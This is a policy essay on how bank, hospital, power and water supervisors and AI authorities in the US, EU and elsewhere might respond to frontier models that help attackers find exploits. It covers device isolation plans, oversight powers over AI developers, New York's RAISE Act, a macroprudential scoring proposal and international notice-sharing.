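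The Change Healthcare attack resembles the 2023 outage at 60 credit unions, on a much larger scale. Geller (2026), in *Experts say healthcare faces cybersecurity crisis*, lists consolidation, regulatory failures and lack of money among the causes of the health sector's risk. Consolidation makes a supplier like Change Healthcare worth attacking even without AI. A better model could let attackers hit several such suppliers in the same month.

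### Four differences between the sectors

| | Banks | Hospitals | Power | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Strong: supervisors inspect firms and order repairs | Split: FDA over makers, HHS over patient data | Strong for the main grid, weaker for local lines | Weak: certificates every five years, none from the smallest |
| Supervisors' technical staff | Specialist examiners, though fewer in the US | Device specialists at the FDA; few people who visit hospitals | Auditors and a round-the-clock sharing centre | A small federal office and state inspectors |
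| Firms' money | Plenty at large banks, little at small ones | Little at rural hospitals | Often recoverable from customers' bills | Little at small utilities |
| Time to repair | Days to weeks for most systems | Months or years, sometimes never | Often until a planned shutdown | Until a contractor can come |

These arrangements are American. Staffing is the hardest part to judge. MedTech Intelligence's *The 510(k) Pathway in 2026* describes a plan to cut the FDA's workforce by 19 per cent, about 3,500 people, but the cuts were aimed at administrative work and may have spared the specialists. The power sector can also call on the Energy Department, while the water sector has no comparable support. The department uses AI to find weaknesses in the grid and to model how critical systems depend on one another, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid,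 military installations* (2026).

Public funding is also uneven. South Dakota alone received $90 million in 2026 for rural health technology and security (Becker's Hospital Review's *South Dakota gets $90M for rural health IT, cybersecurity*). The EPA's 2025 grants for water systems totaled just over $9 million for the whole country and covered extreme weather as well as hacking (EPA, 2025). Only midsize and large systems could apply, so the smallest utilities, which have the least staff, were not eligible.

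### Isolation first, patches later

In letters to hospitals and waterworks, supervisors should ask for plans to isolate devices where they would ask a bank to patch them. Each operator would list the devices it can't patch within, say, 30 days. For each group of devices, it would write down how to disconnect them, who can order this outside working hours, what would still work afterwards and for how long. Health-ISAC has already told hospitals to plan for taking devices offline to patch them. The plan would also have to cover devices that stay offline permanently.

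The operator should then try the plan for one shift, on one ward or at one pumping station. A trial costs some overtime and shows whether the nurses know the doses and whether anyone has the key to the valve house. It also carries some risk to patients, so a hospital should start with a ward that has spare staff. The acting head of CISA said in June that major disruptions to critical infrastructure are inevitable (Geller 2026, *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says*). A technology chief at Corewell Health, a Michigan hospital group, told Becker's Hospital Review that the group assumes attackers will get these abilities and plans for recovery as well as prevention.

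When a new model sets off the supervisor's alarm, the supervisor can tell operators to carry out the relevant part of the plan. It might order them to disconnect controllers from the internet that day but leave pumps connected to the ward network. The FDA could help by asking manufacturers to name the devices they will no longer patch, so that hospitals can isolate or replace those first.

The strongest objection comes from small operators, who say they can't meet new demands. In March 2023 the EPA told states to check cybersecurity during their regular inspections of water systems. Three states and two water associations sued, partly over the cost to small utilities. A court suspended the requirement in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October. Rural hospitals are in a similar position. The National Rural Health Association's *Rural Cybersecurity* (2026) backs bills that would give them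 money and address their shortage of security staff.

The objection holds for expensive requirements. A waterworks with three employees can't monitor its network day and night, and if a supervisor insists, it will buy written policies and change nothing else. But some of the most useful steps cost little. Taking a controller off the open internet, replacing its default password and turning its switch to "run" may take an afternoon. Exempting small utilities from these steps too would leave them exposed, and the EPA reported in February that attacks on small and medium utilities were rising.

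Supervisors could require the cheap steps from everyone and pair the other requirements with an offer of help. For example, a state with 500 small water systems could employ five engineers at $150,000 a year, each visiting 100 systems annually. That would cost $1,500 per system, probably less than one visit from a private consultant. The engineers would find the exposed controllers, write the isolation plan with the operator and return the next year to check that it still works. A utility that turned down the visit would have a much weaker excuse for not meeting the requirements.

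The United States is trying something close to this. Project Lifeline 250, launched in South Carolina on 26 October, offers rural hospitals free services from technology companies for six months (Starks (2026), in *National cyber director rolls out latest pilot in South Carolina*). It extends a model the White House first tried with water systems in Texas (DiMolfetta (2026), in *White House takes Texas water cybersecurity model to rural hospitals*), and the partners will judge which tools suit the whole country. An earlier White House programme for rural hospitals drew criticism that it overlooked flaws in suppliers' software and didn't pay for people to monitor the systems (Connecticut Public (2024)). Free software could likewise fail if a hospital has nobody to run it. The pilot is also due to end in late April 2027, midway through the period when an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6.2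 Astra may arrive.

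## Who has authority over the developer

A supervisor may be able to order a waterworks to take its pumps off the internet, but it usually can't make an AI developer delay a release for a week to give the waterworks time to do so. The developer may not even have to answer the supervisor's questions. An authority over the developer might have any of three powers. The power to demand information would let it obtain test results. The power to inspect would let it send its own staff to run the model or read the company's records, rather than rely on the developer's answers. The power to delay a release or attach conditions to it would let the authority keep a model off the market until the safeguards are better.

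A bank supervisor has close equivalents of all three powers over a bank. Over a developer, it often has none.

| Authority | Demand information | Inspect | Delay or condition a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most sector supervisors | Only if the developer agrees | No | No |
| EU financial authorities, over a critical supplier | Yes | Yes | No, but supervisors can make banks stop using the service |
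| New York's AI office, from January 2027 | Yes | No | No |
| European Commission's AI Office | Yes | Yes, including its own tests | Can restrict or withdraw a model, usually after launch |

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Developers don't need its approval before a launch, so it will mostly act afterwards, which is too late for an open-weight model. In the United States, the closest thing to a power to delay a launch was the Commerce Department's use in June of export controls, which were designed for a different purpose.

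### Oversight of critical suppliers

Financial supervisors usually gain authority over technology companies by treating them as suppliers to regulated firms. A critical third party is a supplier on which so many regulated firms depend that supervisors may oversee it directly.

Under DORA, the EU's three financial authorities choose critical technology suppliers from the registers of technology contracts that financial firms must keep. They look at how many firms use a supplier, how important those firms are, whether they rely on it for critical functions, and how hard it is to replace. The supplier has six weeks to object. If it is based outside the EU, it must set up a European subsidiary within a year or financial firms may no longer use it.

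The first list, published in November 2025, named 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Each supplier has one of the three authorities as its lead overseer, which can demand documents and inspect premises. If a supplier refuses, the overseer can fine it up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it refuses, for up to six months. The overseer's security recommendations aren't binding, but if a supplier ignores them, national supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks suspend or end their use of the service.

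In Britain the Treasury can designate a supplier, after consulting the financial regulators, if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The regulators can then set rules for the supplier, investigate it, and bar it from serving financial firms. The regulators' rules for designated suppliers took effect in January 2025. A year later Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had still not designated any suppliers.

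Adrian and colleagues want authorities to extend this kind of oversight to the big AI providers. It would work well for one sort of risk, an outage that affects many banks at once. If 60 banks relied on a developer's service for fraud detection, supervisors would want to know beforehand how soon the developer could restore the service after an outage and whether the banks could switch to another one.

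Even if the service works perfectly, a criminal could use it to write an exploit for the banks' firewall. Whether the developer counts as critical depends largely on how many banks buy from it, which has little to do with how many attackers use its model. Moonshot AI could put every bank at risk without having any bank customers. The last-resort penalty would make matters worse, because banks would lose a defensive tool while attackers kept using the model.

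Google develops frontier models and also runs a cloud business that is on the EU list. The authorities can ask how the cloud business protects the models it runs for banks, and perhaps how it would warn those banks about a new model. They can't use their power over the cloud business to decide when Google releases a model to everyone else.

### New York's office

New York's RAISE Act takes a more direct route by creating an AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance supervisor. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the department gains authority over large AI developers whether or not they serve financial firms. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Act uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours, instead of 15 days, to report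 a critical safety incident, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The text of the law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also requires large developers to send the office quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, as California does. Developers must register every two years and name three people who will answer questions from the office "or other governmental entities". This may help a water regulator that has never dealt with OpenAI, because it would have somebody to call.

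A large developer must register before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York, but the Act doesn't let the office refuse a registration because a model is dangerous. The office can charge an unregistered developer $1,000 a day. That comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the annual revenue of the smallest developer that must register. The state's attorney general can seek larger penalties for offences such as failing to report an incident, up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

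The definition of an incident, like California's, leaves out much of what a bank supervisor would want to know about. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a cyberattack generally counts only if the model acted without meaningful human supervision and the attack either killed or seriously injured more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion. If a gang directed a model throughout a $2 billion theft from a bank, the theft would fall outside that category because people were supervising the model.

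The office could fix some of this itself, because it can add reporting requirements by rule "to facilitate safety and transparency". That wording seems broad enough to require reports of stolen weights and perhaps of a sharp rise in a model's hacking ability. The office would lose little by trying, though a developer might challenge such a rule in court.

One superintendent is responsible for both the AI office and the bank examiners, which is the more promising feature of the arrangement. In September the department told banks and insurers that the launch of a powerful model can be a reason to update their risk assessments, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*. From January the department may know about such a model before they do. However, the Act limits the quarterly summaries to staff with authority to see them, so the department should decide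 now which bank examiners will have that authority. Otherwise the AI office's information may not reach the examiners.

As of early December, the office, called DIGIT, is just starting up. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the office's first full-time hire on 21 September. Registration opened on 10 November, according to *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (Chip Dispatch, 2026). A week later, the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the Act (*New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, EconoTimes, 2026).

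Two state lawmakers want to go further. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes the bill they introduced in late October. State-licensed examiners would assess developers' safety practices, and developers would report significant increases in a model's risk within 72 hours. DIGIT could limit the computing power developers use for training, and the attorney general could ask a court to restrict a model's deployment in New York. The bill would add the missing powers to inspect and delay. But a ban on deployment in New York wouldn't stop an attacker in New Jersey from using the model against a New York bank, so the 72-hour report would probably help the bank more.

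Congress could also take away much of New York's authority over developers. In July two members of the House introduced a bill that would require independent audits of large developers (Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill would override state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting, including the RAISE Act, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. A single national rule would be simpler for developers, but bank supervisors would be worse off unless the new law also said who has to pass the reports on to them.

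### Who should lead

National security agencies have a strong claim to authority over the developer because they know things that other authorities can't. An intelligence agency may learn that a foreign state has stolen a model, or see a hostile group testing one, months before any bank sees an attack. The agencies can also use classified tests, which developers can't train a model to pass because they have never seen them. They have more practice at keeping secrets than the OCC, whose emails hackers read for almost two years. Executive Order 14409 already lets the director of the NSA decide which models count as covered.

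Intelligence agencies such as the NSA also attack other countries' computers. The NSA reportedly kept a Windows flaw to itself for more than five years, and an agency that keeps flaws secret may not want hospitals to hear about a model that is good at finding them. Its staff are also used to telling as few people as possible, a habit poorly suited to warning 5,000 banks.

Sector supervisors can argue that a model's danger depends on the firms it will be used against. A test may show that a model writes exploits within an hour, but somebody still has to find out whether hospitals could cope. The supervisor can ask the hospitals, and can often order changes if they could not.

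But a developer can't reasonably answer to every supervisor separately. If 20 supervisors could each block a release, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of objecting, at least one would object to

1 − 0.95^20

or about 64 per cent of releases. A supervisor whose job is to protect banks would also get the blame for an attack on a bank and no credit for the medical research that a model made possible. It would tend to ask for delay too often.

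A dedicated AI authority could weigh both. It could employ people who understand the models, compare several developers, and follow a model from training to release. American lawmakers have proposed different versions. A draft House bill would write CAISI into law and have it certify the auditors of large developers, Cybersecurity Dive reports. A 2025 Senate bill would go much further, requiring developers to submit their strongest models for government testing before release (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Nobody could deploy such a model without complying. The Energy Department would run the programme, which would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

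One powerful office is easier to lobby than twenty, and easier for a president to silence. Officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports in 2026, and a licensing authority would face far more pressure than a testing body like CAISI does.

A dedicated authority should probably lead dealings with the developer, because it is the only candidate that could have the power to impose a delay without creating dozens of vetoes. National security agencies would run the classified tests and share the conclusions. Sector supervisors would have a legal right to notice and a right to ask for a delay, provided they name the work their firms would finish in that time, because a delay without such work would only postpone the problem.

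Rivals limit what a delay can achieve. If a supervisor wins D days and another developer will offer an equally capable model in L days, the firms gain at most

min(D, L)

days. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview within 25 days, so even a 60-day delay to a general release of Mythos Preview would have gained them no more than 25, unless the authority had delayed both.

### A design borrowed from bank regulation

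In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) describes in some detail what a lead authority might do. "Macroprudential" rules address risks that build up across a whole industry, such as many banks making the same bad loans. Mehta applies the idea to models that developers use inside their own companies, where the strongest models usually appear first and few laws apply.

Half of the plan adapts the reporting system that Joe O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2024, with a government coordinator at its centre. Reports would cover security breaches as well as dangerous capabilities. Mehta suggests the Commerce Department's export-control bureau as the coordinator, with CAISI doing the technical work. Neither body can legally require these reports, so the plan would begin as a voluntary pilot.

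The other half copies capital rules, under which a bank that takes more risk must fund itself with more of its owners' money. A developer with a riskier model would have to accept tighter controls, such as a more isolated network, slower deployment or more independent audits. Three measures would set the level. One, which Mehta calls effective compute-at-risk, is

C × A × R

where C is the model's effective training compute, A is how independently it can act and R is how many systems and users it can reach. A and R run from 0 to 1 and are relative to the highest level in the industry. Take an invented model with C at 100 and A at 0.8. While it is confined to a small research team and R is 0.1, it scores 8. If the company then connects it to most of its software and R rises to 0.6, it scores 48, and the controls tighten although the model itself hasn't changed.

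Another measure counts the hours that testers have spent attacking the model, giving more weight to independent testers and to those with deeper access. In Mehta's illustrative figures, a thousand hours by fully independent testers would count as 1,000 if they had full access to the model's internals, but as 200 if they had only the public interface. That would give a developer a good reason to grant testers more access. The last measure scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

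Mehta would add a class of "systemically important" AI institutions, modelled on the banks whose collapse could bring down others. These institutions would face the strictest requirements, and controls for the whole industry would tighten when capabilities rose unusually fast. The comparison with banks is partly sound, because a few companies dominate AI, they share suppliers and methods, and a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may defeat another's. A coordinator that received every company's reports could notice this before any single company did.

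The comparison with bank supervision also fails in several places, most of which Mehta acknowledges. Nobody can audit a model's capabilities the way an examiner checks a bank's capital against its accounts, and no market constantly reprices a model's risk as investors do a bank's. Capabilities can change in weeks, while credit booms take years. If the controls fail, no central bank can end the crisis by lending. Mehta concedes that the scores could look more rigorous than they are, but says they should be tested in pilot exercises before anyone relies on them.

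Banks have also learned to understate their risk. Regulators responded by requiring a bank's own estimate to be at least 72.5 per cent of the figure from a standard formula. Mehta wants standard tables for scoring models for the same reason. But because A and R are relative, a model's score could fall without any manipulation. If a rival built a system twice as independent, a model with A at 0.8 would drop to 0.4, but a hospital facing that model would be no safer.

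For a sector supervisor, a deeper difference is that a model can endanger banks while working exactly as its makers intended, whereas a systemically important bank is dangerous when it fails. The bank holds capital to absorb the loss, but a thousand hours of testing a model won't pay for a hospital's ransomware bill. Mehta's measure of reach covers the damage a misbehaving model could do from inside its developer's systems, but little of what a thief could do with a copy. A supervisor should press for the reporting system first, because it would be worth having even if nobody agreed on the scores.

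### Developers in two countries, banks in all of them

Even a well-designed American authority would leave most of the world's supervisors without power over developers. The strongest closed models come from American companies and the strongest open ones from Chinese companies, so the US and Chinese governments have far more influence over releases than anyone else. The EU has legal power over developers because they want to sell there. A bank supervisor in Kenya can write to OpenAI but cannot require it to reply.

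The main forum for this problem in finance is the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 group of large economies set up after the 2008 crisis. It can advise but not give orders. Its chair, Andrew Bailey, who also heads the Bank of England, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors on 28 August 2026 that frontier AI might change the "speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" (Muncaster, 2026, *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*). He asked firms to make sure they could rebuild critical systems on empty machines, and to prepare for disruption at many firms at once.

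Most of this repeats what supervisors had been telling banks since May. The new part was addressed to governments. Bailey, the head of the world's main financial watchdog, called on authorities to support "safe and responsible model release and deployment" (Financial Stability Board, 2026). He also warned that G20 countries lack systems for managing the deployment of advanced models (Reuters, *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says*, 2026). He was saying, in effect, that better-defended banks would not be enough. But finance ministers and central bankers mostly have no power over a release, so they would have to persuade colleagues who do.

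Bailey (2026) wrote to the G20 again in October, before its meeting in Bangkok. The FSB's members then met in Basel on 16 and 17 November and made AI a priority for 2027, according to 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026). Other groups have focused more on banks. The G7 has agreed on joint exercises. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervision, has principles on operational resilience that Adrian and colleagues call an important foundation. But those principles cover how banks can survive a disruption and don't apply to the developer of a model. None of these steps requires one government to tell another that a model is coming.

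### What an agreement to share notices would need

The home supervisor of a large international bank runs a "college" where the bank's foreign supervisors exchange information. An American authority could run a similar college for OpenAI, but it would be harder. A bank's home supervisor needs the foreign supervisors' cooperation because they have power over the bank's local branches. Most countries have no such power over a developer, so the American authority would have less need for their cooperation.

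A workable agreement would have to settle at least these points:

- Sender: the authority in the developer's home country, within a fixed time of receiving the news itself.
- Recipient: one office in each country, which passes the notice to its own bank, hospital, power and water supervisors.
- Content: the same one-page notice that supervisors in the developer's home country get.
- Secrecy: a promise that the recipient's public-records law won't force it to publish the notice, and suspension for a country that leaks.
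- Refusal: if the home government holds a notice back for security reasons, it still has to send a warning by a set date.

Some of the tools for sharing AI reports already exist. In 2025 the FSB finished a common format for reporting cyber incidents at financial firms, which officials could adapt. Narayan (2026) argues in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that American states could send one another confidential AI reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. The RAISE Act lets DIGIT pass reports to "other governmental entities". It doesn't expressly limit these to American ones, though a court might read it that way.

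The hardest choice is how many members to include, because every recipient adds to the risk of a leak. The FSB covers 25 jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, and its regional groups include roughly 70 others. Leaving those others out would make a leak less likely but hurt the countries whose banks have the least help. A compromise is to send the full page to the smaller group and, a few days before release, a shorter warning to everyone.

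The United States would have reasons to take part, even though most notices would be about its own developers. American banks use foreign clearing houses and payment systems, and they would suffer if one of these stopped. They also need to know what Chinese companies are about to release, such as the next Kimi model. China belongs to both the G20 and the FSB, but it is unlikely to send notices without getting any in return, so the United States would have to offer its own. Each government would probably trust the other with no more than a page containing a date and a few test results.
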